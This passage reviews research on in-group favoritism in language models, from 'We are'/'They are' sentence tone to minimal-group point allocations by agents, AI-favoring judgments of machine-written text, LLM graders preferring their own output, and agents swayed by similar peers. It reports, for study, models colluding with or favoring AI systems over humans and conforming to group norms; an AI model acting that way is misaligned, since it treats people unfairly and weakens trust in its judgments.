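In the largest test, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models each write about 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and about 1,000 beginning with "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Hu and colleagues called it ingroup solidarity if a model's "We are" sentences were more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility if its "They are" sentences were more often negative, although "hostility" is a strong word for a difference in tone.

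Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrase, 52 showed the first pattern and 50 the second. Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30 percent of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, 93 percent higher odds would mean that about 45 percent of its "We are" sentences were positive.

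People write this way too. In four large collections of web text, "We are" sentences had 68 percent higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, which had 70 percent higher odds of being negative. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

These results probably don't involve a group to which the model belongs. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, described "a group of talented young people" in one sentence, it was continuing the sentence as a human writer might, not counting itself among talented young people or AI systems. Human writers tend to speak well of "us", and the test shows that models learn this habit from their training text. The habit is not yet favoritism, but it is a reason to expect favoritism once a model does place itself in a group.

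Further training weakened the bias. Most chat models could not sensibly complete "We are" or "They are" on its own, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a sentence beginning with one of those phrases. These models were generally less biased, and several showed no detectable bias. In comparisons between related models, instruction tuning reduced hostility but not solidarity, while training on human preferences tended to reduce both. The result for preference training is less certain because those models received the longer prompt, which sometimes lowered the bias and sometimes raised it in the few models that could handle both prompts.

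*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found similar differences in Mandarin. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent. A model may therefore sound fairly balanced on average and still produce its most toxic sentences about outgroups.

Hu and colleagues also tested how much the bias depends on training text. They gave three families of older models extra training on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83 percent higher after "They are". After it, the figures were 361 and 550 percent. The researchers then repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 model, leaving out some of the posts' sentences. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us",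 or half of the negative ones about "them", made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more, and removing all of both returned it to about its original level or lower.

Developers can evidently control this bias through the data. But the filter removed almost exactly the kind of sentence that the test counts, so the drop in the score is unsurprising. Nobody tested whether the filtered model would also divide money more fairly between two groups.

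The same bias appears in real use. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, the odds of a positive sentence were 80 percent higher when a model wrote "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57 percent higher when it wrote "They are". For users' sentences, the odds were 86 and 158 percent higher. Since users were harsher about "them" than the models were, some of the models' bias may come from agreeing with users.

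### From pronouns to points

Researchers can give "we" a definite meaning by assigning the model an identity. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved toward Republican positions when told it was a Republican. They also found that models given political identities disfavored the other side about as strongly as they favored their own, and that gender identities produced the same pattern. Prompting a model to adopt the viewpoint of the side it had initially disfavored reduced the bias.

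But a Republican persona comes with well-known opinions about Democrats, so a model can infer what to write from its knowledge of American politics. Minimal groups remove this shortcut because nobody has opinions about a newly created group. In a second paper from 2026, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, Lee sorted language-model agents into arbitrary groups and had each agent make a single allocation. The agents favored their own group, although they had never interacted with the recipients and, as in Bristol, had nothing to gain or lose.

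Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, measured how group labels affect favoritism in 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one version of the task, an agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and keeps none itself. The groups have arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Chen recorded how many more points the agent gave the member of its own group than the other member when the prompt showed the group labels, and subtracted the same difference when the prompt hid them. The result is the label effect. If an agent splits the points evenly without labels, an 8 to 2 split in its own group's favor with labels is an effect of 6, and the largest possible effect is 10. The table shows ten of the models.

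| Model | Label effect, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |

In the upper part of this range, "human-like" understates the favoritism. The boys who divided 23 points between a Klee and a Kandinsky member gave their own group between 57 and 61 percent on average, although the options on their page went up to 78 percent. An agent with a label effect of 9.6 gives its own group about 98 percent, assuming it would otherwise split the points evenly. GPT-5.6 Terra hardly made the compromise between favoritism and fairness that most people make.

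But three of the newest models in the study showed no label effect and divided the points evenly. So favoritism toward an arbitrary group isn't inevitable in language models, and it doesn't grow steadily with capability. Chen's results don't establish why these models differ. Their developers may have trained them to be fair, or the models may treat an allocation between Blue and Gold as an obvious test of bias.

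The size of the effect also depends heavily on the exact task. Rewording the prompt changed it by 3 to 5 points, and replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When agents could keep points for themselves, the effect shrank by more than half in every OpenAI model where it had been above 3 points, but by only about a quarter in Claude Haiku 4.5. A score from one version of the task therefore does not reliably predict how strongly a model would favor its group elsewhere.

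### Models that know the experiment

Few of Tajfel's participants guessed the hypothesis, but language models are trained on text that describes his experiments, often including the results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by running several versions of classic psychology experiments on models. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. Some used the textbook version, with groups named after Klee and Kandinsky, while others used groups with nonsense names, assigned by a coin flip.

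For the minimal group task, Bose used gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model refused to divide the points surprisingly often. With Klee and Kandinsky groups, it refused 14 percent of the time when the task looked routine and 24 percent when the prompt named the experiment. With the nonsense groups, naming the experiment instead lowered refusals from 19 to 10 percent, perhaps because the name made it clearer that a coin-flip group was harmless. Adding one sentence that described the model as agreeable or disagreeable cut refusals to below 5 percent in every version.

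When the prompt named the experiment and the model answered, it showed modest favoritism. Without a personality or with the agreeable one, the in-group's lead was 22 to 25 percent of the available points for the textbook groups and 13 to 15 percent for the nonsense groups. Bose puts the usual human figure at about 35 percent. The refusals make these numbers hard to interpret, because the answers that remain may not be typical. If the model refused a quarter of the time and would have split the points evenly in those cases, a measured lead of 22 percent would fall to about 17 percent overall.

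A different experiment suggests that naming a task in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Bose showed the same model a line-judging task in which several other participants all gave the same obviously wrong answer. The model never went along with them when the task looked routine, but it did so 83 percent of the time when the prompt used the textbook version and identified it as a conformity experiment. In some replies, it gave the correct answer and then said it would follow the group. Two other models hardly changed their answers.

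Minimal group studies of models rarely name the experiment, but a model can easily recognize it from the task of dividing something between two arbitrary groups. The model may therefore be copying what it has read about the experiment. Models show less favoritism toward nonsense groups, which fits this explanation but could also mean that they take obviously fictional groups less seriously. Better evidence would come from tasks that don't look like psychology, such as having an agent assign computing time to jobs from two departments.

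### When the other group is human

The comparison most relevant to AI systems that see themselves as one group is between agents and people. Wang and colleagues created 64 agents in two groups and had them choose columns from two-row, 13-column matrices like those in Tajfel's booklets. In one condition both groups consisted of agents, and in the other the prompts described the second group as entirely human.

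Agents divided points using three families of matrices (double-penalty, equal-penalty and half-penalty), which differ in how much the out-group member loses for each point the in-group member gains. In all of them, more for one recipient means less for the other, so the choices can show whether an agent favors its group, but not whether it would give up points for its group to put it ahead, as in choosing 7/1 over 19/25. For comparison, agents also divided points between two members of the same group, to show what split they treat as the middle.

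When both groups were agents, the choices shifted toward the in-group member in all three families. When the second group was human, the agents chose columns near the middle, much as they did when both recipients came from the same group. At face value, this counts against premise 2.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as a warning. They think agents have absorbed a general tendency to favor their own group from human writing, and that a separate norm of treating humans fairly holds this tendency back. The norm operates only when an agent recognizes that it is dealing with a human. When agents were unsure whether the other side was human, favoritism could return.

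This is a serious weakness if their account is right, because an agent often can't tell who is behind a message. A customer may write through an AI assistant, or a company's software may pass on a request without identifying its source. A norm that depends on recognizing people protects them least when people and machines use the same channels.

The experiment is also compatible with a simpler account, in which the agents never saw humans as an out-group. Models often write "we" the way people do, and their developers train them to help whoever they are talking to. If so, favoritism returned under uncertainty because the recipients might have been ordinary agents from the other group, and this explanation doesn't require a norm to have failed. Both accounts predict the results that Wang and colleagues report, but their predictions would differ if an agent had to divide points between a human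 and an agent outside its own group. An agent that sees AI systems as "us" and is only holding back should favor the other agent, at least when it is unsure about the human, whereas an agent with no such attachment shouldn't.

The two conditions also differ in more than whether people are involved, because "human" is a meaningful description, while the groups in the all-agent condition were arbitrary. A further test could use another company's agents as the second group. If agents still favored their own group, a meaningful label alone could not explain why favoritism disappeared with humans.

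In at least one setting, models favor humans over AI agents. *PowerBench* (2026) compared how 24 models responded to power-shifting requests from humans and from AI agents. The models refused the AI agents more often, and this bias grew with capability. For each standard deviation increase in capability, the odds of refusing an agent rose by 20 percent relative to the odds of refusing a human. The study detected no such growth on control requests.

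Models may refuse AI agents more often out of caution rather than prejudice. Someone who manages a company's accounts might reasonably be more careful about giving new powers to a program than to a colleague, and developers probably want models to share that caution. But if identifying as an AI produced strong favoritism toward other AI systems, we would expect some sign of it in requests like these, and the bias goes in the opposite direction.

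### Siding with a similar peer

Groups also form around resemblance, without an explicit label. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents short descriptions of people to play and tested whether they were more easily misled by agents playing similar people. An agent first answered a question on its own. Two others then argued for different answers, one with a description much like the agent's own and one with a very different one. The researchers counted only cases where the agent had started with the correct answer. In the main test, both of the others were wrong, so the agent could not have favored one because its answer was correct.

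GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all gave up correct answers more often for the similar peer, and the difference grew as the gap in similarity widened. When only one peer spoke, the same wrong answer was more persuasive from the similar one. Similar peers also misled GPT-4o more than dissimilar peers did when the dissimilar peers outnumbered them three to one. When the researchers removed the descriptions and left the answers unchanged, the bias nearly vanished.

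Correct answers also helped more when they came from a similar peer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from a dissimilar peer. The simplest remedy that Lei and colleagues tried, instructing the agent to judge arguments only on their logic, worked best.

The bias was stronger in subjects that the model found difficult. Across 57 subjects, its correlation with the model's unaided accuracy was −0.70. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on similarity when it can't reason its way to an answer, as people under mental strain fall back on shortcuts. But part of this pattern may come from how they measured bias, which was the rate at which the agent adopted the similar peer's wrong answer minus the same rate for the dissimilar peer. If the similar peer is always twice as persuasive, the rates might be 40 and 20 percent on hard questions and 4 and 2 percent on easy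 ones. The measured bias would then be 20 points on the hard questions and 2 points on the easy ones, even though similarity mattered just as much on both.

Self-categorization theory predicts this kind of trust in similar others, but role-play could explain it equally well. A model answering as a retired farmer may use another farmer's opinion as a clue to what its character would say. The characters were also all human, so the finding may not carry over to AI systems. If it does, an agent might trust other agents more when their system prompts resemble its own.

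### A preference for machine-written text

An AI system could favor the work of other AI systems without knowing who produced it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Language models then wrote their own versions. They wrote the advertisements from a list of features extracted from the original, and the abstracts from the full text of the paper without its abstract. In a separate query, the researchers asked a model which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The prompts did not say who had written the descriptions.

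Models might prefer machine-written text because it is better, so Laurito and colleagues gave human research assistants the same choices. They counted this preference as bias only to the extent that models showed it more often than people did. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the machine-written description.

| Description written by | Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
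|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The difference is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. They also may not be a fair measure of quality, because a model reads every line of an advertisement and may reward a thorough list of features that a person would skim. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models might choose differently.

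Some models also tended to choose whichever item came first, which could hide part of the bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, which balances out this tendency but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model automatically picks the first item 80 percent of the time and otherwise compares the two, choosing the machine-written one in 90 percent of those cases. The automatic choices split evenly between the two kinds of text, so the model chooses machine-written text 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of the time overall, despite its strong preference when it compares them.

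Whatever its size, this bias favors machine-written text regardless of who uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write her advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI agent selling the same product. Laurito and colleagues therefore worry about people who can't or won't pay for such help, and about a future economy in which AI agents trade mainly with each other. They can't say what causes the bias. One possibility is that human writing sometimes contains signs of the author's class or nationality that models penalize and that machine-written text lacks.

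Models behave similarly when they act as graders, which developers often have them do because human graders are slow and expensive. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models recognize their own text and favor it. This might look like loyalty to oneself, and the result of Laurito and colleagues might look like loyalty to AI systems in general.

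Familiarity could explain both, because some texts are much easier for a language model to predict than others. A simple measure of this is the average, over a text, of the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. The score is −1 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and −3 if every token has a probability of 1/8. A model's own writing tends to score high, because the model selects tokens largely by their probability. Other models' writing should also score fairly high, because those models were trained on similar text and tuned in similar ways. Human writing is more irregular and would usually score lower.

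If a model judges more predictable text to be better, it will prefer its own writing to that of other models, and theirs to most human writing, even if it has no concept of AI systems as a group. Unlike group identity, this explanation also predicts that people who write like a chatbot will benefit too.

An experiment with much simpler systems supports the idea that familiarity alone can look like group bias. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned entirely from rewards and raw images, without any human text, so they can't have copied a human prejudice. They came to treat others differently according to an arbitrary color because they had more experience with one color and had learned to associate it with reward. Enough good experiences with the other color removed the bias, but unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

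A model may favor machine-written text because of its style, its label, or both. Researchers can separate these effects by attaching false labels. If the model rates human-written text higher when the prompt attributes it to an AI, the label matters. If machine-written text keeps its advantage when the prompt attributes it to a human, style matters.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used this method on groups of agents built on different models. Telling the agents which model family each of them belonged to made them cooperate less. Some groups received false family names and others neutral labels, so the researchers could attribute the effect to the identity shown in the prompt rather than to differences in how the models write. The paper also cites 2026 research in which debating agents weighted their own earlier answers differently from those of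 other agents, and hiding who had said what reduced the difference.

Labels can therefore affect how agents treat each other even when style doesn't explain it, but the labels in that experiment distinguished one model family from another, not AI systems from humans. Laurito and colleagues didn't state a label, so their results can't come from one. When a model grades a mixture of human and machine work, removing the authors' names would prevent only favoritism based on labels. The grader would still see how each text is written, and if familiarity is the cause, it would still favor the machine-written ones.

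## What drives favoritism: self-esteem, reciprocity or group norms

A group label alone made many language models favor their own group, while three of the newest ignored it. Unless we know why a label has this effect, it is hard to say whether it would carry over to a new setting, such as a team of AI systems and humans. Psychologists have debated why labels have this effect on people since the Bristol experiments. Favoring the group might raise a person's self-esteem, make a confusing situation clearer, bring favors in return, or just be what other members seem to expect. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about how a model would behave.

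### Self-esteem

Tajfel and Turner proposed that people favor their group to think well of themselves. Rubin and Hewstone (1998), in *Social identity theory's self-esteem hypothesis*, split this into two claims. The first is that favoring the group raises self-esteem, and the second is that people with low self-esteem favor their group more because they need the boost. They reviewed more than 40 studies and found no convincing evidence for the full hypothesis. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024), in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*, report that the review found more support for the first claim than for the second.

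Rubin and Hewstone partly blamed the questionnaires, which mostly measured how people generally feel about themselves as individuals, whereas the theory is about how they feel at a given moment as members of a particular group. Beating the Kandinsky group by a few pence might briefly please a boy without changing how he generally feels about himself.

Later evidence hasn't supported the second claim. Aberson and colleagues pooled 34 studies in 2000 and found that people with high self-esteem showed more favoritism than people with low self-esteem. Rivera and colleagues pooled 37 studies, with up to 15,764 participants, and looked separately at what people thought of each group. People with low self-esteem thought less well of both groups, especially their own, which is odd if they were using the comparison to feel better. The link between self-esteem and opinions of the out-group also appeared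 only for real groups, not for minimal ones.

The evidence that a need for self-esteem drives favoritism is weak even in people, so this mechanism is a poor basis for predictions about AI models. If the need did drive favoritism in people, a model could still imitate the pattern. It would then favor its group more after reading that the group had just lost at something, and describe itself more positively after favoring the group.

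### Uncertainty

Michael Hogg and his colleagues proposed that people identify with groups because they dislike being unsure of who they are or how to act, and they can learn both from belonging to one. On this view, the minimal group experiments produce favoritism because the task is so strange that participants rely on the only information they have, their group assignment.

Mullin and Hogg (1998), in *Dimensions of subjective uncertainty in social identification and minimal intergroup discrimination*, varied how unsure participants were about the task and about the situation. Participants with a group label identified more with their group and discriminated more when either kind of uncertainty was high. Grieve and Hogg (1999), in *Subjective Uncertainty and Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Situation*, got a clearer result in two further experiments, where people discriminated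 only when they had a group label and felt uncertain.

If that is right, sorting people into categories isn't enough to make them discriminate. The evidence is weaker on how uncertainty increases discrimination. Mullin and Hogg found only partial support for the idea that it does so by making people identify with the group.

A model has no obvious reason to find uncertainty unpleasant, but it can have more or less information. Its closest equivalent to uncertainty might be how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers. The theory would then predict the most favoritism when a model has no information about the others except their labels, and less as it gains experience with them. Lei and colleagues' finding that similar peers mislead models more in difficult subjects fits this prediction, although their measure of bias could also have produced that pattern.

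### Expected favors

In the Bristol experiments, each boy's own payment depended on what the other boys gave him. He might therefore have favored his group hoping that its members would favor him in return. His choices couldn't influence theirs, because nobody else would see them before choosing, but he may have acted on a habit that is usually beneficial.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi developed this idea into a theory called *bounded generalized reciprocity*. The reciprocity is generalized because any member of the group may return a favor, and bounded because outsiders take no part in the exchange. Yamagishi calls the expectation of this exchange the "group heuristic". He argues that it can sustain itself, because where most people favor their own group and groups are closed to outsiders, people are better off favoring their own group too.

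Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) ran the key test in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*. They changed the task so that participants' own rewards did not depend on other participants. The participants still had group labels, but the favoritism disappeared.

*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* describes another test, in which Jin and Yamagishi had people play a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In one condition, both players knew they belonged to the same group, and in the other only the participant knew. Someone who just likes their own group should cooperate equally in both conditions, but someone who expects a favor in return should cooperate more when the partner also knows, because a partner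 who doesn't know has no reason to treat them as a fellow member.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many such experiments, measuring favoritism as *d*, the difference between how people treat the two groups divided by the standard deviation. Favoritism was stronger when both sides knew about the membership. It was also about twice as strong when people's outcomes depended on each other (*d* = 0.42) as when one person simply gave to another (*d* = 0.19). Assuming normal distributions, a random person dealing with an in-group member is more generous than a random person dealing with an outsider about 62 percent of the time at *d* = 0.42 and 55 percent at *d* = 0.19, compared with 50 percent if there were no favoritism.

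Expected favors seem to explain much of human favoritism, but a little remains when people expect nothing in return. Imagawa and colleagues still call the role of expected cooperation elusive.

Reciprocity theory predicts that a model will favor its own group when other agents can reward it, and will show little or no favoritism when they can't. It also predicts less favoritism when the recipient doesn't know which group the model belongs to.

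### What the group expects

In 1970, Tajfel first explained favoritism by saying that people had learned a general norm of how to behave toward outsiders. He and Turner later replaced this explanation with the wish for a positive self-image. Iacoviello, Kulich and Spears (2023) revived the norm explanation in *A normative perspective of discrimination in the minimal group paradigm*. A *group norm* is the behavior that members of a group are seen to show or approve. They argue that people in minimal groups discriminate because they think other members expect it and they want to be good members.

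Researchers tested the effect of group norms on 410 Americans in groups with made-up names. Before participants allocated points, the researchers told some of them that, according to surveys, members of their group thought people should favor the group. They told the rest that members thought people should not. Of those told that people should favor the group, 33 percent chose the unequal option, compared with 17 percent of the others.

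The kind of inequality mattered more. Some participants could raise each in-group member from 10 points to 30 without taking points from the other group, and 48.5 percent did. Others could cut each out-group member from 10 points to −10 with no benefit to their own group, and 10 percent did. Some of those who chose the first option may have just wanted to hand out as many points as possible, but that wouldn't explain why the stated norm roughly doubled the rate of both choices.

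The influence of group norms can look much like *experimenter demand*, the old objection that participants only do what they think the experimenter wants. An earlier experiment by Iacoviello and Spears helps distinguish the two. Participants discriminated as much when told to think about how fellow group members would see them as when given no such instruction. They discriminated less when they thought about how social scientists would see them. If they had been discriminating to please the experimenters, thinking about social scientists should have made them discriminate more.

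Other evidence also points to norms. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviews experiments since 1970 on what strengthens or weakens discrimination between minimal groups, and reports particularly strong evidence that reminders of norms affect this discrimination. *On the social inappropriateness of discrimination* (Barr, Lane and Nosenzo, 2017) reports that people consider it less inappropriate to discriminate between trivial laboratory groups than between nationalities. People may therefore discriminate more when the groups are meaningless, because favoring the Klee group seems harmless.

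If norms drive favoritism in models too, agents should copy whatever norm they can see, even if that norm is to treat everyone equally or to favor outsiders. None of the other three explanations predicts that an agent would favor outsiders just because its own group does.

### Ten rounds of watching others

Chen's study separates the effect of a group label from the effect of what agents have seen, so it can test several of these predictions together. In the basic version, eight agents running on the same model belong to two groups with arbitrary names. The software reassigns the names for each society, so no name has a fixed meaning. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log records what each agent gave and received, and the groups of everyone involved.

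Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, with no memory of earlier ones. Chen varied what the agent could see, such as the log or the group labels. The *label effect* is how many points visible labels add to the in-group member's lead when the agent has seen no history. The *history effect* is how many points the ten rounds add to that lead when the labels are visible. Chen ran about 4,400 societies across fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

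Agents can keep some points in the *stake* version of the task but none in the *costless* version. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points in the costless version, the median effect fell from about 6 points in that version to about 2 in the stake version.

The history effect was mostly larger in the stake version than in the costless version. For GPT-4.1 mini, ten rounds of history added only 0.4 points to the lead in the costless version but 3.8 in the stake version. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models had a history effect of about 3.5 to 8 points in the stake version. The effect was small in the costless version partly because many agents were already giving nearly everything to their own group because of the label, which left little room for an increase.

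History also affected how agents treated strangers. When two newcomers joined with group labels but no record, GPT-4.1 mini's history added 3.5 points to the lead of the newcomer from its own group. The effect grew with the number of rounds agents had seen, then leveled off. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its maximum after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial somewhere between 10 and 20 rounds.

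Uncertainty reduction does not easily explain why favoritism grows with experience. An agent that has watched ten rounds usually favors its group more than one that has watched none, even though it knows far more about the task and the other agents.

Some of these numbers depend on how many points the agents gave away. Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten points, and with a history they kept at most 2.8. An agent that keeps 8 points and gives the other 2 to its own group has a lead of only 2. If it gives all ten points to its own group once it has a history, the lead rises to 10, although outsiders receive nothing in either case. The label effect may similarly have dropped under a stake partly because agents had fewer points to divide. In one test, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would otherwise have divided the remaining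 six evenly, the in-group member received about 72 percent of them, a modest decline from the 80 percent that a lead of 6 represents in the costless version.

The prompt's wording also matters, especially for less capable models. When Chen rewrote the stake task in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect disappeared and GPT-4o's fell from 2.5 to 0.6. Nine stronger models kept a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those models. The label effect under a stake stayed small under every wording.

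### Histories written by the experimenter

Generosity alone can't explain the results Chen got by replacing the ten rounds with invented ones, because it can't make agents favor the other group. In one script, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group generally favored itself, but the in-group member the agent now had to consider had been stingy to it, while the outsider had been generous.

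The table gives the lead for some of the models in the stake version. The agents could see everyone's group in the log, but the decision itself showed no labels. A negative number means the outsider received more.

| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
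| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After ten rounds of even splits, no model had a lead above 1.6. After watching its own group favor the other side, every model did the same, including those not in the table. Only the group-norms explanation predicted this reversal. Chen adds that the reversal is evidence against the suspicion that agents merely repeat what they have read about minimal groups, since they would not have read in any textbook that they should favor the Gold group because the Blue group did.

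But an agent whose own group favors outsiders has also received less from its own members than if they had favored it, so giving more to the outsider could partly be reciprocity for that treatment. To see which past behavior mattered, Chen also showed agents only part of the script in which each group favors itself. Some saw only their own past choices and nothing about what they had received. The lead was still between 4.5 and 8.2 points on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, which reciprocity can't explain.

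Conformity to the group doesn't fully explain the favoritism either, because these agents saw only their own supposed past choices. They may just have continued a pattern, as language models learn to do in pretraining. GPT-6 Astra is the best example of an agent that follows others. Its lead was 0.2 after it saw only its own past choices and 5.0 after it saw only everyone else's.

### A person's record against a group's label

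Some agents kept favoring their group when a decision showed no group labels. Chen tested whether this reflected a lasting hidden bias, as earlier research had interpreted it, or whether the agents remembered the individuals. The test gave the same two recipients new names, so that the agent could no longer match them to its log. With labels hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the in-group's lead in Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 6.6 to 0.1. With labels visible, the new names changed little or nothing.

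Agents could decide whom to favor either by recognizing a particular agent from the log or by reading a label and applying what they had learned about the group. When neither was possible, they showed no detectable bias.

*On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment* reports something similar in people. Makimura and Yamagishi repeated Karp and colleagues' experiment with groups whose members had really interacted. This time, people favored their group even when they had nothing to gain from the other members. They said this was because they liked those members as individuals, rather than because they identified with the group. They also wanted to raise those members' payments rather than widen the gap between the groups. A history of interaction can therefore produce favoritism even when people identify little with their group. Part of the history effect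 in models may work the same way, but not the part that extends to strangers.

The last column of the table shows whether group membership or generosity mattered more when the two conflicted. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest favored their own group. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back toward the group. With GPT-4.1, the insider's lead rose from −1.6 to 0.5. Removing labels from a decision may therefore help a less capable model judge others by their conduct.

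### Why three fair models are less alike than they look

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism in the live societies, with or without a history. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet became strongly partial after a history in which each group favored itself, as the table shows. They had been fair in the live societies because the other members were copies of themselves that also started out fair, so they had no favoritism to imitate.

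Opus, however, followed its group in favoring outsiders but had a lead of only 0.8 when its group favored itself. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favor its own side.

A developer who tested only copies of Astra together would conclude that it doesn't favor its own group. If the developer then placed one copy in a team whose other agents already favored their own group, that copy might soon do the same. Opus would probably resist better, although the evidence comes from only a few societies and Chen did not run Anthropic's most capable model. The Claude results also come from fewer tests than the OpenAI results, and Chen tested no other developer's models.

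### Does this contradict reciprocity?

Karp and colleagues found that people stopped favoring their group once they had nothing to gain from the others. Many of Chen's models did nearly the opposite, favoring their group most when the prompt told them they would receive nothing. When Chen deleted only the words "you receive nothing either way", the share of replies that gave all ten points to one recipient fell from more than half to 25 percent. If the models were hoping for favors in return, deleting words that seem to rule out any benefit would have given them no reason to become less partial.

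This makes expected favors an unlikely cause of the label effect in models. But it doesn't test the theory directly, because the sentence could mean only that the agent gains nothing from this division. Although the boys in Bristol gained nothing from their own divisions either, they did receive what others gave them. To repeat Karp and colleagues' experiment, researchers would have to tell some agents that their total is fixed and others that it depends on what other agents give them. They could also tell an agent whether the recipient knows which group the agent is in, as Jin and Yamagishi did with people.

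Chen suggests that a free choice between two recipients encourages a model to play the role of a group member. The sentence about receiving nothing may strengthen this effect by making it clear that only the group is left to consider.

The history effect fits reciprocity much better. Agents gave more after a history of exchange, and most of the stronger models rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. But this is mostly reciprocity between individuals. Yamagishi's theory is about exchange limited to the group, which doesn't fit an agent that readily returns favors to outsiders. The theory is more useful for explaining the treatment of labeled newcomers, who had done nothing for the agent and received points only because of their group. An agent might expect them to return favors as familiar members of the group did, or it might simply be treating them the way its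 group treats members. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Conformity or identity?

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen groups do, and that the study provides no evidence of a fixed disposition to favor their own group. On this reading, we can learn about an agent's past from its favoritism, but little about how it sees itself.

In self-categorization theory, following a group's norms is one of the main effects of having a social identity. An agent that favors outsiders because its own group does so may therefore be acting on its social identity. If so, conformity and identity are not competing explanations.

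The reply is partly convincing, but it needs evidence that membership affects which norms an agent follows. In people, stronger identification can increase conformity, at least to some norms. Jetten, Spears and Manstead (1997), in *Strength of identification and intergroup differentiation*, told 191 psychology students either that psychology students cared about students in other subjects or that they mainly looked after themselves. They used slanted questionnaires to make some students identify more strongly with their subject than others did. The students then divided pages in the university newspaper among psychology and two other subjects.

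When the norm was to favor their own group, students who identified strongly with it gave psychology 47 percent of the pages, compared with 40 percent from those who identified weakly. When the norm was fairness, the figures were 41 and 42 percent, so stronger identification did not make people fairer. The difference was also not statistically significant when the students divided money instead of pages.

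Every group of students gave psychology significantly more than the other subjects, even when they had learned that their fellow students valued fairness. Chen's models, by contrast, split almost evenly after a history of even splits. Perhaps people have an attachment to their group that these models lack. But the comparison is rough, because ten consistent rounds are stronger evidence of a norm than a single report about other students, and the students had chosen to study psychology.

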